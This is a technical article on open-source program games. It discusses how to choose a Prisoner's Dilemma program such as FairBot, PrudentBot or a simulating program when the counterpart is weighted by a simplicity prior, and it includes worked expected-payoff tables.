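# Choosing a cooperative program when the counterpart is drawn from a simplicity prior

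## Choosing a program to play against an unknown program

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's source code and then picks an action for its player. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mainly because programs that can read each other can sustain cooperation where ordinary players have no reason to cooperate. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the model fits smart contracts, AI agents with open code, and some human institutions whose rules outsiders can inspect.

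Most of this work is about which pairs of programs are stable once both players have settled on them. A designer who must submit a program without knowing the counterpart (the other program in the game) has a different problem, because a program that does well against one counterpart can do badly against another. One response is to treat the counterpart as a random draw from a probability distribution over programs and submit the program with the highest average payoff. A simplicity prior, which gives shorter or simpler programs more weight, is one candidate for that distribution.

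### Cooperation between programs that read each other

The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose once, at the same time, between cooperating and defecting. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
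| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player starts with a payoff of 1. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so a player gets exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing their own choice alone.

Submitting programs makes a difference only if the programs use what they read. CliqueBot, for example, compares the counterpart's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. A program can reproduce its own text for this comparison by a standard trick called quining. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave this kind of solution its name. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither player can get a higher payoff by switching programs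 while the other player's program stays the same.

Two CliqueBots meet that condition. They find identical text, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, so the player who switched can earn at most 1. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the program, which is older than its name, to McAfee in 1984 and to Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). Rubinstein described it again in 1998.

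CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Oesterheld explained this weakness to Filan in the February 2026 podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Suppose two designers both choose CliqueBot, but one leaves an extra space in the code or writes the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". The texts no longer match, so both programs defect and the designers get 1 each, even though they had the same cooperative idea. They could prevent this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but designers who work separately can't do that.

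Nakayama generalized Howard's program to one that also recognizes similar programs. A designer could also add a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the designer then has to know the set of cooperators in advance. They wanted a program that could determine whether an unfamiliar counterpart was worth cooperating with.

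### How the other programs decide

CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, and neither uses the counterpart's code. They matter mostly as counterparts for other programs to respond to.

FairBot searches for a proof that the counterpart will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that is strong enough to describe what programs do. As long as those axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. No algorithm can decide in general whether a proof exists, so the ideal FairBot is not strictly a program, and a working version checks only proofs up to some fixed length.

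Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which is less obvious. Each seems to be waiting for the other, so it is natural to expect that neither will find a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that they asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% predicted defection. Cooperation follows from Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Critch showed that the result still holds when the programs search only proofs of limited length, provided the limits are large enough. The two programs need not have the same limit or the same source code.

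PrudentBot adds a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the counterpart cooperates with it and that the counterpart defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3, whereas FairBot cooperates and gets 2. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot will not find a false proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it contains no such false proofs, so PrudentBot runs its second test in a slightly stronger system, which adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

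The simulating program, which Oesterheld introduced in 2019 as ε-grounded FairBot, does not need proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the counterpart's code with itself as the input and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one copy cooperates outright, and every copy above it then cooperates too. Without the outright cooperation, the chain would never end. It contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 9 when ε is 0.1. Cooper and colleagues consider it a practical advantage that the program is easy to write and can play against counterparts, such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything.

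The leap of faith has a price, since a defector can live off it. Suppose the counterpart cooperates with probability q. The simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the counterpart earns 1 − q + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q], which simplifies to 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q. That rises with q only if ε is below one half. So for the payoffs above, full cooperation is a best reply to the simulating program whenever ε is at most 1/2. (Oesterheld has a limit of 2/3, for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation is worth more.)

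The next table shows how all six programs play against one another. Each cell gives the row program's action, then the column program's action, then the row player's payoff. C is cooperation, D is defection, and ε marks a simulating program that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise defects. The actions follow from the definitions and from the theorems of Barasz and colleagues and Oesterheld, and the payoffs are calculated from the first table. The proof-based programs can search far enough to find the proofs they need.

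| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Simulating program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C C, 2 | C D, 0 | C D, 0 | C C, 2 | C D, 0 | C C, 2 |
| **DefectBot** | D C, 3 | D D, 1 | D D, 1 | D D, 1 | D D, 1 | D ε, 1 + 2ε |
| **CliqueBot** | D C, 3 | D D, 1 | C C, 2 | D D, 1 | D D, 1 | D ε, 1 + 2ε |
| **FairBot** | C C, 2 | D D, 1 | D D, 1 | C C, 2 | C C, 2 | C C, 2 |
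| **PrudentBot** | D C, 3 | D D, 1 | D D, 1 | C C, 2 | C C, 2 | D ε, 1 + 2ε |
| **Simulating program** | C C, 2 | ε D, 1 − ε | ε D, 1 − ε | C C, 2 | ε D, 1 − ε | C C, 2 |

PrudentBot's failure to cooperate with the simulating program is in a way an accident. The simulating program cooperates unconditionally with probability ε, even against DefectBot, so PrudentBot can never prove that it is certain to defect against DefectBot. Oesterheld shows that a relaxed PrudentBot, which requires only that its opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, does cooperate with the simulating program as long as θ is no greater than 1 − ε. With that change, FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program all cooperate with one another, and any pair of them is a program equilibrium.

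### Why equilibrium does not pick a program

Equilibrium analysis rules out very little. Seven of the 21 pairings in the table are program equilibria, assuming ε is at most 1/2. In one of them, two DefectBots get 1 each. In the other six, each program gets 2: CliqueBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program, each paired with a copy of itself, and FairBot paired with FairBot, PrudentBot or the simulating program.

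There are many more programs to choose from than these six. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach by randomizing independently, provided each player gets at least the minimum the other can hold them to, which is 1 in this game. His program, like CliqueBot, checks whether the other program's text matches its own. If it does, the program plays the agreed probabilities, and if not, it punishes the other player. In Oesterheld's example from the interview with Filan, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player earns 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first player still has no reason to switch, because any other program would earn them at most 1. The same reasoning works for every split in which the less generous player cooperates at least half the time.

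Even if a designer aims for mutual cooperation at 2 each and sets aside the lopsided equilibria, there are several programs to choose from, and they do not all cooperate with one another. CliqueBot and FairBot each appear in a cooperative equilibrium, but they defect against each other. Equilibrium only requires that each program be a best reply to the one the other player submitted, so it can guide only a designer who already knows the other program. Critch and colleagues go further, arguing that if designers cannot foresee the result of a single game between two fully specified programs, as the guesses about FairBot suggest, it makes little sense to model those designers as being in equilibrium with each other.

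Equilibrium also doesn't capture some differences that a designer would care about. FairBot and PrudentBot are best replies to each other and to themselves. But PrudentBot earns 1 more than FairBot against CooperateBot, and the original PrudentBot earns 1 − 2ε less than FairBot against the simulating program. Neither difference matters in an equilibrium between FairBots and PrudentBots, because neither of those counterparts is present.

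The literature usually asks for a robust program, meaning one that cooperates with a wide range of sensible counterparts, however their source code is formatted. This is a reasonable demand, and on any informal reading FairBot meets it better than CliqueBot. But Oesterheld, who used the word "robust" in the title of the 2019 paper, told Filan that robustness is an intuitive notion and "isn't formalized" as a solution concept the way Nash equilibrium is. A game theorist who came to see the poster for the 2024 paper found the lack of a formal definition strange.

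The obvious way to formalize robustness is to require that a program respond only to what the counterpart does, not to how its code looks. Barasz and colleagues prove a version of this for a class of proof-based programs that includes FairBot and PrudentBot. But Filan points out that this rule doesn't require a program to treat two CliqueBots alike when their code differs only in spacing, because they behave differently. Each cooperates with its own copies but not with the other's. It is also unclear how tolerant a robust program should be. Oesterheld sees no settled answer to how much it should punish a counterpart that defects 5% of the time.

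The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the task as designing agents that would do well against "a variety of likely opponents", and acknowledges that the criteria of success are vague. Much of this vagueness comes from the word "likely".

### Maximizing expected payoff

The alternative is to say outright how likely each counterpart is. Let w(q) be the probability that the counterpart is program q, and let u(p, q) be the payoff to a designer who submits p against q. The value of submitting p is then

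V(p) = Σ w(q) · u(p, q),

with the sum running over every program the counterpart might be, and the designer submits a program with the highest value. No program does best against every counterpart, so the weights have to settle which losses are worth taking.

As a toy case, suppose the counterpart is CooperateBot with probability c, FairBot with probability f, and DefectBot otherwise. From the table, DefectBot earns 1 + 2c on average and FairBot earns 1 + c + f, so DefectBot is the better submission exactly when CooperateBot is more likely than FairBot. PrudentBot earns 1 + 2c + f, which is at least as good as either. Now suppose the counterpart can also be a simulating program with probability s, reducing DefectBot's probability by the same amount. PrudentBot stays ahead of FairBot only if c is greater than (1 − 2ε)s, so even the ranking of two programs that cooperate with each other depends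 on which other programs the counterpart might be.

Some existing disputes look like disagreements about w. Barasz and colleagues think it is clearly right to defect against CooperateBot. They compare it to a cold virus that could have mutated into something worse but didn't, and nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting friends. Oesterheld is less sure, and told Filan that the answer depends on where the counterpart came from. A rock with "cooperate" written on it deserves no cooperation. A CooperateBot from someone who has published on program equilibrium may deserve it, because that person may have randomized between CooperateBot and a second program that checks how its counterpart treats CooperateBot.

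Barasz and colleagues come close to stating a distribution over opponents. They describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, and so rewards the wrong behaviour. They set it aside because nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot "arising naturally", whereas programs like CooperateBot and FairBot are bound to appear. They wondered whether that reasoning could be formalised elegantly. Weighting programs by their simplicity is one attempt, though TrollBot's definition is hardly longer than FairBot's.

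## Turning simplicity into probabilities over counterpart programs

The counterpart could be any of infinitely many programs, so giving them all the same positive weight w(q) would make the total infinite. A simplicity prior avoids this by giving longer programs less weight. The usual way to build one comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin founded the field independently in the 1960s.

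### Weights that add up to at most one

Programs are strings of bits, and the obvious way to weight an n-bit program, by the probability 2^(−n) that n coin flips produce it, does not give a probability distribution over all strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so the strings of each length have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes this as the problem with Solomonoff's original idea.

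The solution is to allow only programs that mark their own end. A set of strings is prefix-free if none of them is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free set, but with 1101 added the set would no longer be prefix-free, because 1101 begins with 110. A machine reading a program from a prefix-free set bit by bit can always detect when it has reached the end. Bédard points out that real programming languages already work like this, since they have instructions for beginning and ending a program.

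For any prefix-free set, the weights 2^(−length) add up to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality. To prove it, we can treat each string as the first binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The numbers that start with 10 fill the interval from 1/2 to 3/4, which has length 1/4, and in general an n-bit string fills an interval of length 2^(−n). Two of these intervals overlap only if one string is the beginning of the other. In a prefix-free set they never overlap, so their total length can't exceed 1. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix-free set with those lengths.

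Here is a toy language with five programs:

| Program text | What the program does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | Cooperates | 1/4 |
| 010 | Defects | 1/8 |
| 011 | Works out what 00 would do, then does the opposite | 1/8 |
| 100 | Checks whether the other text matches its own, then defects either way | 1/8 |
| 101 | Runs FairBot, which is a built-in command | 1/8 |

The weights add up to 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is the probability that the coin flips start with 11, in which case the machine runs forever. Dividing each weight by 3/4 gives a probability of 1/3 for 00 and 1/6 for each of the others.

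### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

The length of a source file is a poor measure of its simplicity. A million blank lines make a file enormous, but "add a million blank lines" is a short instruction. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of the counterpart's source code x corrects for this. It is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes the reference machine print x. The Solomonoff prior gives x the weight 2^(−K(x)). Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant, but that constant can matter a great deal when the programs are short.

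Another version uses the probability that the reference machine prints x when fed coin flips. This probability, P(x), is the sum of 2^(−length) over every program that prints x, not only the shortest. In Bédard's example, a string has three shortest programs and four that are one bit longer, so P(x) is at least five times 2^(−K(x)). The coding theorem shows that P(x) is never more than a constant times 2^(−K(x)), with the same constant for every x.

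A string that many programs output must also have a short program. A machine can run all programs side by side and keep a running total of the weight behind each output. Whenever the total for a string passes another power of 1/2, the machine reserves a code word for that string, with a length of about −log₂ of the total. The Kraft inequality guarantees that it never runs out of code words. The reference machine can simulate this process with a fixed number of extra bits, so K(x) is at most −log₂ P(x) plus a constant. Both P(x) and 2^(−K(x)) are called the Solomonoff prior, and the difference between them rarely matters for source code.

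### Weighing texts and weighing behaviours

In the toy language, the most probable text is 00, which is CooperateBot, but the most probable behaviour is unconditional defection, because three texts produce it with a total weight of 3/8, against 1/4 for unconditional cooperation. After normalization, the counterpart is DefectBot with probability 1/2, CooperateBot with probability 1/3 and FairBot with probability 1/6. The blog post *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that summing the weights of equivalent programs is a better measure of simplicity, because a program shouldn't be penalized for an arbitrary choice when every other choice would have worked equally well. Under this measure, two 17-bit programs that do the same job count as much as one 16-bit program.

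A counterpart's behaviour is its full map from source codes to actions. A designer can safely add up the weights of texts with the same behaviour only if the program being considered for submission would treat all of those texts alike. CliqueBot reads text, so it can treat two counterparts differently even if they would act identically against everyone. Even FairBot, with a limited proof search, might find a proof about 010 and miss the longer one about 011. The basic weights in V(p) therefore have to be weights of texts.

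The shortcut also favours programs that don't refer to themselves. All programs that always defect behave identically, but two differently worded FairBots behave differently against some counterparts. For example, against a program that cooperates only with the first FairBot's exact text, the first FairBot cooperates and the second defects. A designer can still group them because they act alike against all six programs in the previous section's table, but this requires a judgement about which counterparts matter.

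*Meaningful Information* defines the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it, but notes that checking a program against a function would mean comparing them on infinitely many inputs. A complete list of a counterpart's actions is also infinite, whereas the coding theorem relies on finite outputs. For infinite lists, *Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov, 2023) proves a weaker bound. If all the programs for a list have a combined weight of 2^(−20), the shortest has at most about 40 bits, plus a small correction, where the coding theorem would give about 20. Solovay's earlier bound was about 60. The best possible factor, which is 2 in the new bound, is known only to lie between 1 and 2. A behaviour could therefore be much more likely than the length of its shortest program suggests.

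### Programs that never answer

Some programs never pick an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by considering only "mutually halting" sets, in which every program stops and returns an action when it reads any program in the set, including itself. This restriction works well for a short list of chosen programs, but it is harder to impose on a prior over all programs because whether a program halts can depend on what it reads.

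For example, a program might cooperate with an exact copy of itself and otherwise run the counterpart's code and copy the result. This program halts against itself and against CooperateBot, and so does a second version with an extra space in its code. But if the two versions meet, each runs the other and neither halts. A mutually halting set can contain either version but not both, so there is no single largest set for the prior to cover.

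A designer could instead require the counterpart to halt on every possible input. This strict rule keeps CliqueBot and any FairBot with a limited proof search, but it excludes the simulating program, which can get stuck running a counterpart that never stops. Alternatively, the designer could allow every program and decide how to treat one that never returns an action. If that counts as defection, a program that searches for proofs without limit works as a FairBot, because its endless search against DefectBot counts as defecting. The strict rule would exclude this program.

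Some probability is also lost earlier, when the reference machine never finishes printing a source code. The probability that the machine halts on coin flips, called Ω, is less than 1. No program can compute Ω, but a program can approach it from below by running every input and adding up the probabilities of those that halt. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* notes that dividing by the total gives true probabilities but makes them harder to approximate. The designer doesn't need this division, because it multiplies every V(p) by the same number and leaves the ranking of submissions unchanged. Counting a silent counterpart as a defector, however, can change the ranking, because it adds new cases to the average.

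### What the prior guarantees

Every source code has some description, so the Solomonoff prior gives every computable counterpart a positive weight. It also satisfies a stronger property called dominance. Suppose someone proposes a rival prior, and a machine can generate counterparts with the rival's probabilities from coin flips. The reference machine can simulate that machine after reading some fixed number of bits, r, that describe it. Those r bits come up with probability 2^(−r), and from then on the simulation produces each counterpart exactly as often as the rival prior says. So for every x,

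P(x) ≥ 2^(−r) · rival(x).

This covers all computable rivals and those that a program can only approximate from below. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove a closely related result for priors over sequences. Solomonoff priors are exactly the mixtures that give positive weight to every distribution in this class, provided a program can approximate the weights from below. Here, each distribution is a guess about the population the counterpart comes from. A designer who doesn't know which guess is right could average over all of them, giving simpler populations more weight, and would arrive at the same kind of prior.

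However, this guarantee is weak in a single game. Suppose the true population takes 100 bits to describe and 30% of its members are FairBots. Dominance guarantees only that FairBot's weight is at least 0.3 × 2^(−100), or about 2 × 10^(−31). In sequence prediction, where the theory comes from, a small starting weight does little harm because the fixed factor matters less as the predictor sees more data. A designer who submits one program for one game sees no data, so dominance ensures that every computable counterpart has some weight but doesn't make the weights realistic.

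### Charging for running time

The Solomonoff prior doesn't depend on how long a program runs, which matters a great deal for programs that search for proofs. An instruction to check every possible proof of up to 100 bits takes very few bits to write, and one without the limit takes even fewer. But 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text, and there are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of up to that length. At a billion checks a second, an unsuccessful search would take about 80 trillion years.

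Levin's complexity measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t(p, x),

taken over programs p that print x, where |p| is the length of p and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turn this into a prior in which each program has the weight 2^(−|p|)/t. They show that all the strings no program can compute within t steps have a combined weight of at most 1/t. Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, is equivalent up to a constant factor to using 2^(−2|p|)/t, so it penalizes length twice as heavily. Both priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but neither is computable in polynomial time.

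These priors assign lower probability to strings that take longer to print. Applied unchanged to source code, they would not account for the counterpart's running time, because a machine can print FairBot's code quickly even if FairBot runs slowly. The designer has to penalize the time the counterpart spends playing. But that time depends on the program the counterpart reads, so its probability would depend on what the designer submits. One way to avoid this is to time every candidate counterpart on the same fixed set of inputs.

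With that change, a FairBot that checks every string of up to k bits incurs a penalty of about k + 1 bits whenever its search fails, so a limit of 100 bits divides its weight by about 2^101. The simulating program with ε = 0.1 needs about ten runs on average when it meets its own copy, a penalty of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The constant programs lose almost nothing. Among the cooperative programs, penalising running time therefore moves weight from those that search for proofs to those that simulate. A faster proof search would have a smaller penalty, but its code would be longer.

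### Length caps and automata

A simpler approach is to ignore every program longer than some limit. The sum in V(p) then has finitely many terms, but dominance fails, because a counterpart one bit over the limit has zero weight. A length limit also does not exclude slow programs. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, by Calude and Stay, assumes a computable probability distribution over running times and shows how to calculate a time after which an N-bit program that is still running has less than a 2^(−k) chance of ever halting. In its small example, six of the eight 3-bit programs halt, the last of them at step 16. A designer could use such a cutoff to discard programs that are probably stuck, but it could also mistakenly discard a long but bounded proof search, since that is a rare, slow program that does halt.

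Calude and Stay give every N-bit program the same weight, which can still amount to a simplicity prior. If the machine ignores everything after the end of a program, then a 10-bit program followed by arbitrary filler accounts for 2^(N − 10) of the 2^N possible texts, so its share is 2^(−10), as before.

For repeated games, another option is to count the states of a finite automaton, a machine that moves among a fixed number of internal states as it reads its input. With two possible inputs and two actions, each state needs one bit for its action and log₂ n bits for each of its two successors, where n is the number of states. The whole automaton takes n(1 + 2 log₂ n) bits if the starting state is fixed. There are therefore 64 automata with two states, and the number grows so quickly with n that giving each automaton a weight of 2^(−n) would make the total infinite. The designer has to base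 the weights on the length of the full description, not just the number of states.

Automata always finish their turn quickly, but they are badly suited to reading source code. To recognize one particular text of m bits and reject all others, an automaton needs more than m states. Its own description, written out as above, has at least as many bits as it has states, so it can never recognize itself, and even CliqueBot cannot be written as an automaton. Automata are more useful when the input is the other player's previous moves.

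### Which programs to rule out first

If a designer already knows something about the counterpart, they can rule out some programs and divide the weights of the rest by their total. This leaves the relative weights of the remaining programs unchanged, but it can greatly change which program the designer should submit.

Requiring the counterpart to halt rules out programs that search for proofs without limit or get stuck in simulations. No algorithm can apply this filter perfectly. Running a program can show that it halts on one input text, but not that it halts on all of them.

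Another filter keeps only programs that respond to what they read, on the assumption that nobody would enter a program game just to ignore the other program. It removes CooperateBot, DefectBot and all their disguised versions, such as 011 and 100 in the toy language, where FairBot's probability rises from 1/6 to 1. FairBot would gain less in a real language, because "Cooperate if the other text has an even number of bits" also passes the filter and is far shorter than FairBot. Much of the weight would go to programs like this one, which react to superficial features of the text. Duclaux and colleagues instead assume that every constant program is always available.

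The last filter keeps only programs that a payoff-seeking designer would choose. Discarding every program that isn't a best reply to some program is not enough, because it removes nothing with the payoffs used here. Take any program q that always halts, and let r be the program that cooperates with the exact text of q and defects against everything else. Against r, q earns at least 2 and every other program earns at most 1, so q is the unique best reply. The argument applies to DefectBot, TrollBot and the program that counts bits. It also applies to r, so repeating the test doesn't help.

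The filter can remove programs only if we specify what the other designer believes. If the other designer also starts from a simplicity prior and maximizes expected payoff, the filter leaves only the program with the highest expected payoff under that prior, or a few if there is a tie. To apply the filter, the first designer must therefore solve the other's problem, which is the same as their own. Treating the two choices as independent is a further assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops it by using a joint prior over an agent and its surroundings, including other agents.

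## Which program earns the most on average

With a weight for every counterpart, a designer can calculate V(p), the average payoff from submitting program p. Players maximize the same average in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024). In its "subjective equilibrium", each player submits the program with the highest expected payoff under their own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about the other's program. The paper places only a few conditions on those beliefs, and a simplicity prior is one way to specify them.

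The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs give V(p) a simple form. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so if the weights add up to 1 and no program randomizes,

V(p) = 1 − G + 2R,

where G is the total weight of the counterparts that p cooperates with, and R is the total weight of the counterparts that cooperate with p. DefectBot has the lowest possible G, which is zero. Whether another program can beat it depends on how much extra R that program gets for its G.

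### When the weights matter

Because p reads q before acting, it can adapt its action to its counterpart. PrudentBot, for example, earns as much as any program can against both CooperateBot and FairBot, so a designer who expects one of those two can submit PrudentBot without knowing which is more likely.

The weights matter when a single choice affects the payoff from more than one counterpart. The simplest case involves a program, here called the protector, that cooperates only if it can prove that its counterpart would cooperate with CooperateBot. A program must defect against CooperateBot to earn 3 from it, but the protector will then defect against that program.

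Let c be CooperateBot's weight and j the protector's. Cooperating with CooperateBot adds c to G and j to R, so by the formula p earns more on average exactly when 2j is greater than c. More generally, if p's other actions stay the same, cooperating with a counterpart q subtracts w(q) from p's average and adds twice the weight of all the counterparts that cooperate as a result, minus twice the weight of any that stop cooperating. For example, cooperating with FairBot, whose weight is f, subtracts f and adds 2f.

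This trade-off came up in 2013 on LessWrong, the discussion site where Barasz and colleagues announced their paper. One commenter described a BabyBear, whose behavior is left unspecified, and a MamaBear, which cooperates with you if and only if you cooperate with BabyBear. The commenter called the ratio of MamaBears to any particular BabyBear "an empirical question". If BabyBear always cooperates, the ratio that matters is one half.

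### No program is best against every counterpart

As the previous section showed, every program Y is the unique best reply to the counterpart that cooperates only with Y's exact text, so no program is best against all such counterparts.

The same counterpart can also determine which program earns the most on average. If it has weight w, then V(Y) is at least 2w, and V(X) is at most w + 3(1 − w) for any other program X. So if w is above 3/4, Y earns more on average than any other program, whatever the remaining counterparts do.

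Barasz and colleagues make the point with a counterpart that cooperates with everyone except X. This may seem to depend on reading names, so they also consider modal agents, which are proof-based programs like FairBot that respond only to behaviour. The restriction doesn't help much, because if two modal agents ever act differently towards some modal agent, a third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

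Another obstacle is a family of programs called WaitFairBot, numbered by K. Each behaves roughly like FairBot, but proving that it cooperates requires more consistency assumptions as K grows. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. A designer can always add more assumptions and cooperate with a few more counterparts, so this class may have no best program even for a fixed prior. Under a simplicity prior, the loss from stopping at a finite number of assumptions is small, but it shrinks slowly as more are added, because a huge round K like 10^100 has a short description and therefore a relatively high prior probability.

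Commenters on LessWrong came to the question of the prior in the same way. One pointed out that for any rival to PrudentBot, some field of opponents favours the rival, because the field could consist of programs that recognize the rival's code, cooperate with it and defect against everyone else. The discussion then turned to what an average field would be, and someone suggested one containing "bots with probability corresponding to their (Kolmogorov) complexity of code". The commenters did not work out which bot would win in that field.

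If the prior gave every possible behaviour the same weight, defection would be the best choice. The counterpart's action towards each possible text would be a separate coin flip, so R would be 1/2 for every submission, V(p) would be 2 − G, and DefectBot would get the maximum of 2. Cooperation earns more than defection only if the prior favours counterparts that reciprocate.

### A worked example with five counterparts

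The following example is an original calculation. Its code lengths are assumptions and do not come from any real programming language. The counterpart is one of five programs, with these weights:

| Counterpart | Length in bits | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 4 | 1,024 | 48.8% |
| DefectBot | 4 | 1,024 | 48.8% |
| Protector | 9 | 32 | 1.5% |
| FairBot | 10 | 16 | 0.8% |
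| PrudentBot | 14 | 1 | 0.05% |

Each program's relative weight is 2^(−length) multiplied by 2^14, and the five weights add up to 2,097. Before normalization, the five programs account for only about 13% of the coin-flip probability. On a real machine, other programs would account for some of the rest.

The protector cooperates with CooperateBot, FairBot and its own copies, since all of them provably cooperate with CooperateBot. It defects against PrudentBot, which also defects because it finds no proof that the protector will cooperate. The other results are the same as in the first section. The next table shows each submission's payoff against each counterpart, its average payoff, and its average with the two constant programs excluded as counterparts.

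| Submission | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Protector | FairBot | PrudentBot | Average | Average without constant programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.985 | 1.35 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.977 | 1.00 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.512 | 2.00 |
| Protector | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.511 | 1.98 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.022 | 1.96 |

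PrudentBot earns the most on average, but its ability to cooperate earns it only 17/2,097, or about 0.008, more than DefectBot. The margin is small because the two constant programs hold 97.7% of the weight, and PrudentBot and DefectBot get the same payoffs from them. V(p) doesn't penalize length, but PrudentBot is ten bits longer than DefectBot, so a penalty of 0.001 per bit would put DefectBot first.

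Subtracting one row from another gives the thresholds. With c, f, p and j for the weights of CooperateBot, FairBot, PrudentBot and the protector:

- DefectBot beats FairBot when c is greater than f + p + j.
- PrudentBot beats FairBot when c is greater than j.
- PrudentBot beats DefectBot by f + p, so it is always ahead in this field.

DefectBot's weight appears in none of these, because all three submissions get 1 from it. In the example, c is 1,024 units, well above the thresholds of 49 in the first comparison and 32 in the second. As in the first section, a simulating program with weight s raises both thresholds by (1 − 2ε)s. If ε is 0.1, FairBot would earn more than PrudentBot on average only if that program were more likely than CooperateBot.

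PrudentBot is the best possible submission here, not just the best on the list. No program can get more than 1 from DefectBot or more than 2 from FairBot or PrudentBot, and PrudentBot already gets all of that. The only remaining choice is whether to cooperate with CooperateBot. Defecting yields 3 from CooperateBot and 1 from the protector. Cooperating yields 2 from CooperateBot and, if the program then defects against the protector, 3 from the protector. Defecting against CooperateBot is therefore better whenever c is greater than 2j, which is the same rule as before.

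Without the constant programs, the second option wins. A program that defects against the protector's exact text and otherwise runs FairBot gets 2.65. The protector cooperates with this program because it checks how the program would treat CooperateBot and finds that it would cooperate. FairBot, the best program on the list, gets exactly 2.00 because it reaches mutual cooperation with all three remaining counterparts.

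### Two short programs missing from the list

TrollBot is the protector with DefectBot's name in place of CooperateBot's. The two names have the same length in the example, so TrollBot should also take 9 bits. Adding it to the full field doesn't change the order. Adding it to the field without constant programs makes CooperateBot the best of the five submissions, at 1.98, and lowers FairBot to 1.60. CooperateBot is the only submission that would cooperate with DefectBot, so it is the only one TrollBot cooperates with.

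So even with the constant programs removed, FairBot is not as safe a choice as it seemed. The filter removes CooperateBot and DefectBot as counterparts but keeps programs, such as TrollBot, whose moves depend on how a submission would have treated those two. In the full field, cooperating with DefectBot lowers a program's payoff, which keeps TrollBot's influence small.

The second missing program is FairBot with one word changed. It cooperates if it can prove that the counterpart will *defect* against it. No sensible designer would submit this, but a simplicity prior over all programs weights them only by length, and there is no obvious reason for the inverted version to be longer than the original.

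DefectBot gets 3 from the inverted program, because the proof that DefectBot defects is trivial. PrudentBot gets only 1. To prove that PrudentBot will defect, the inverted program would have to prove that PrudentBot's search for a proof will fail, and Peano arithmetic can't establish that. So the inverted program finds no proof and defects, as does PrudentBot. If the inverted program is 10 bits long, DefectBot averages 1.984 and PrudentBot 1.977, which reverses their order. In general, DefectBot beats PrudentBot when 2a is greater than f + p, where a is the inverted program's weight. When FairBot and its inversion are equally long, this holds unless PrudentBot is more likely than FairBot.

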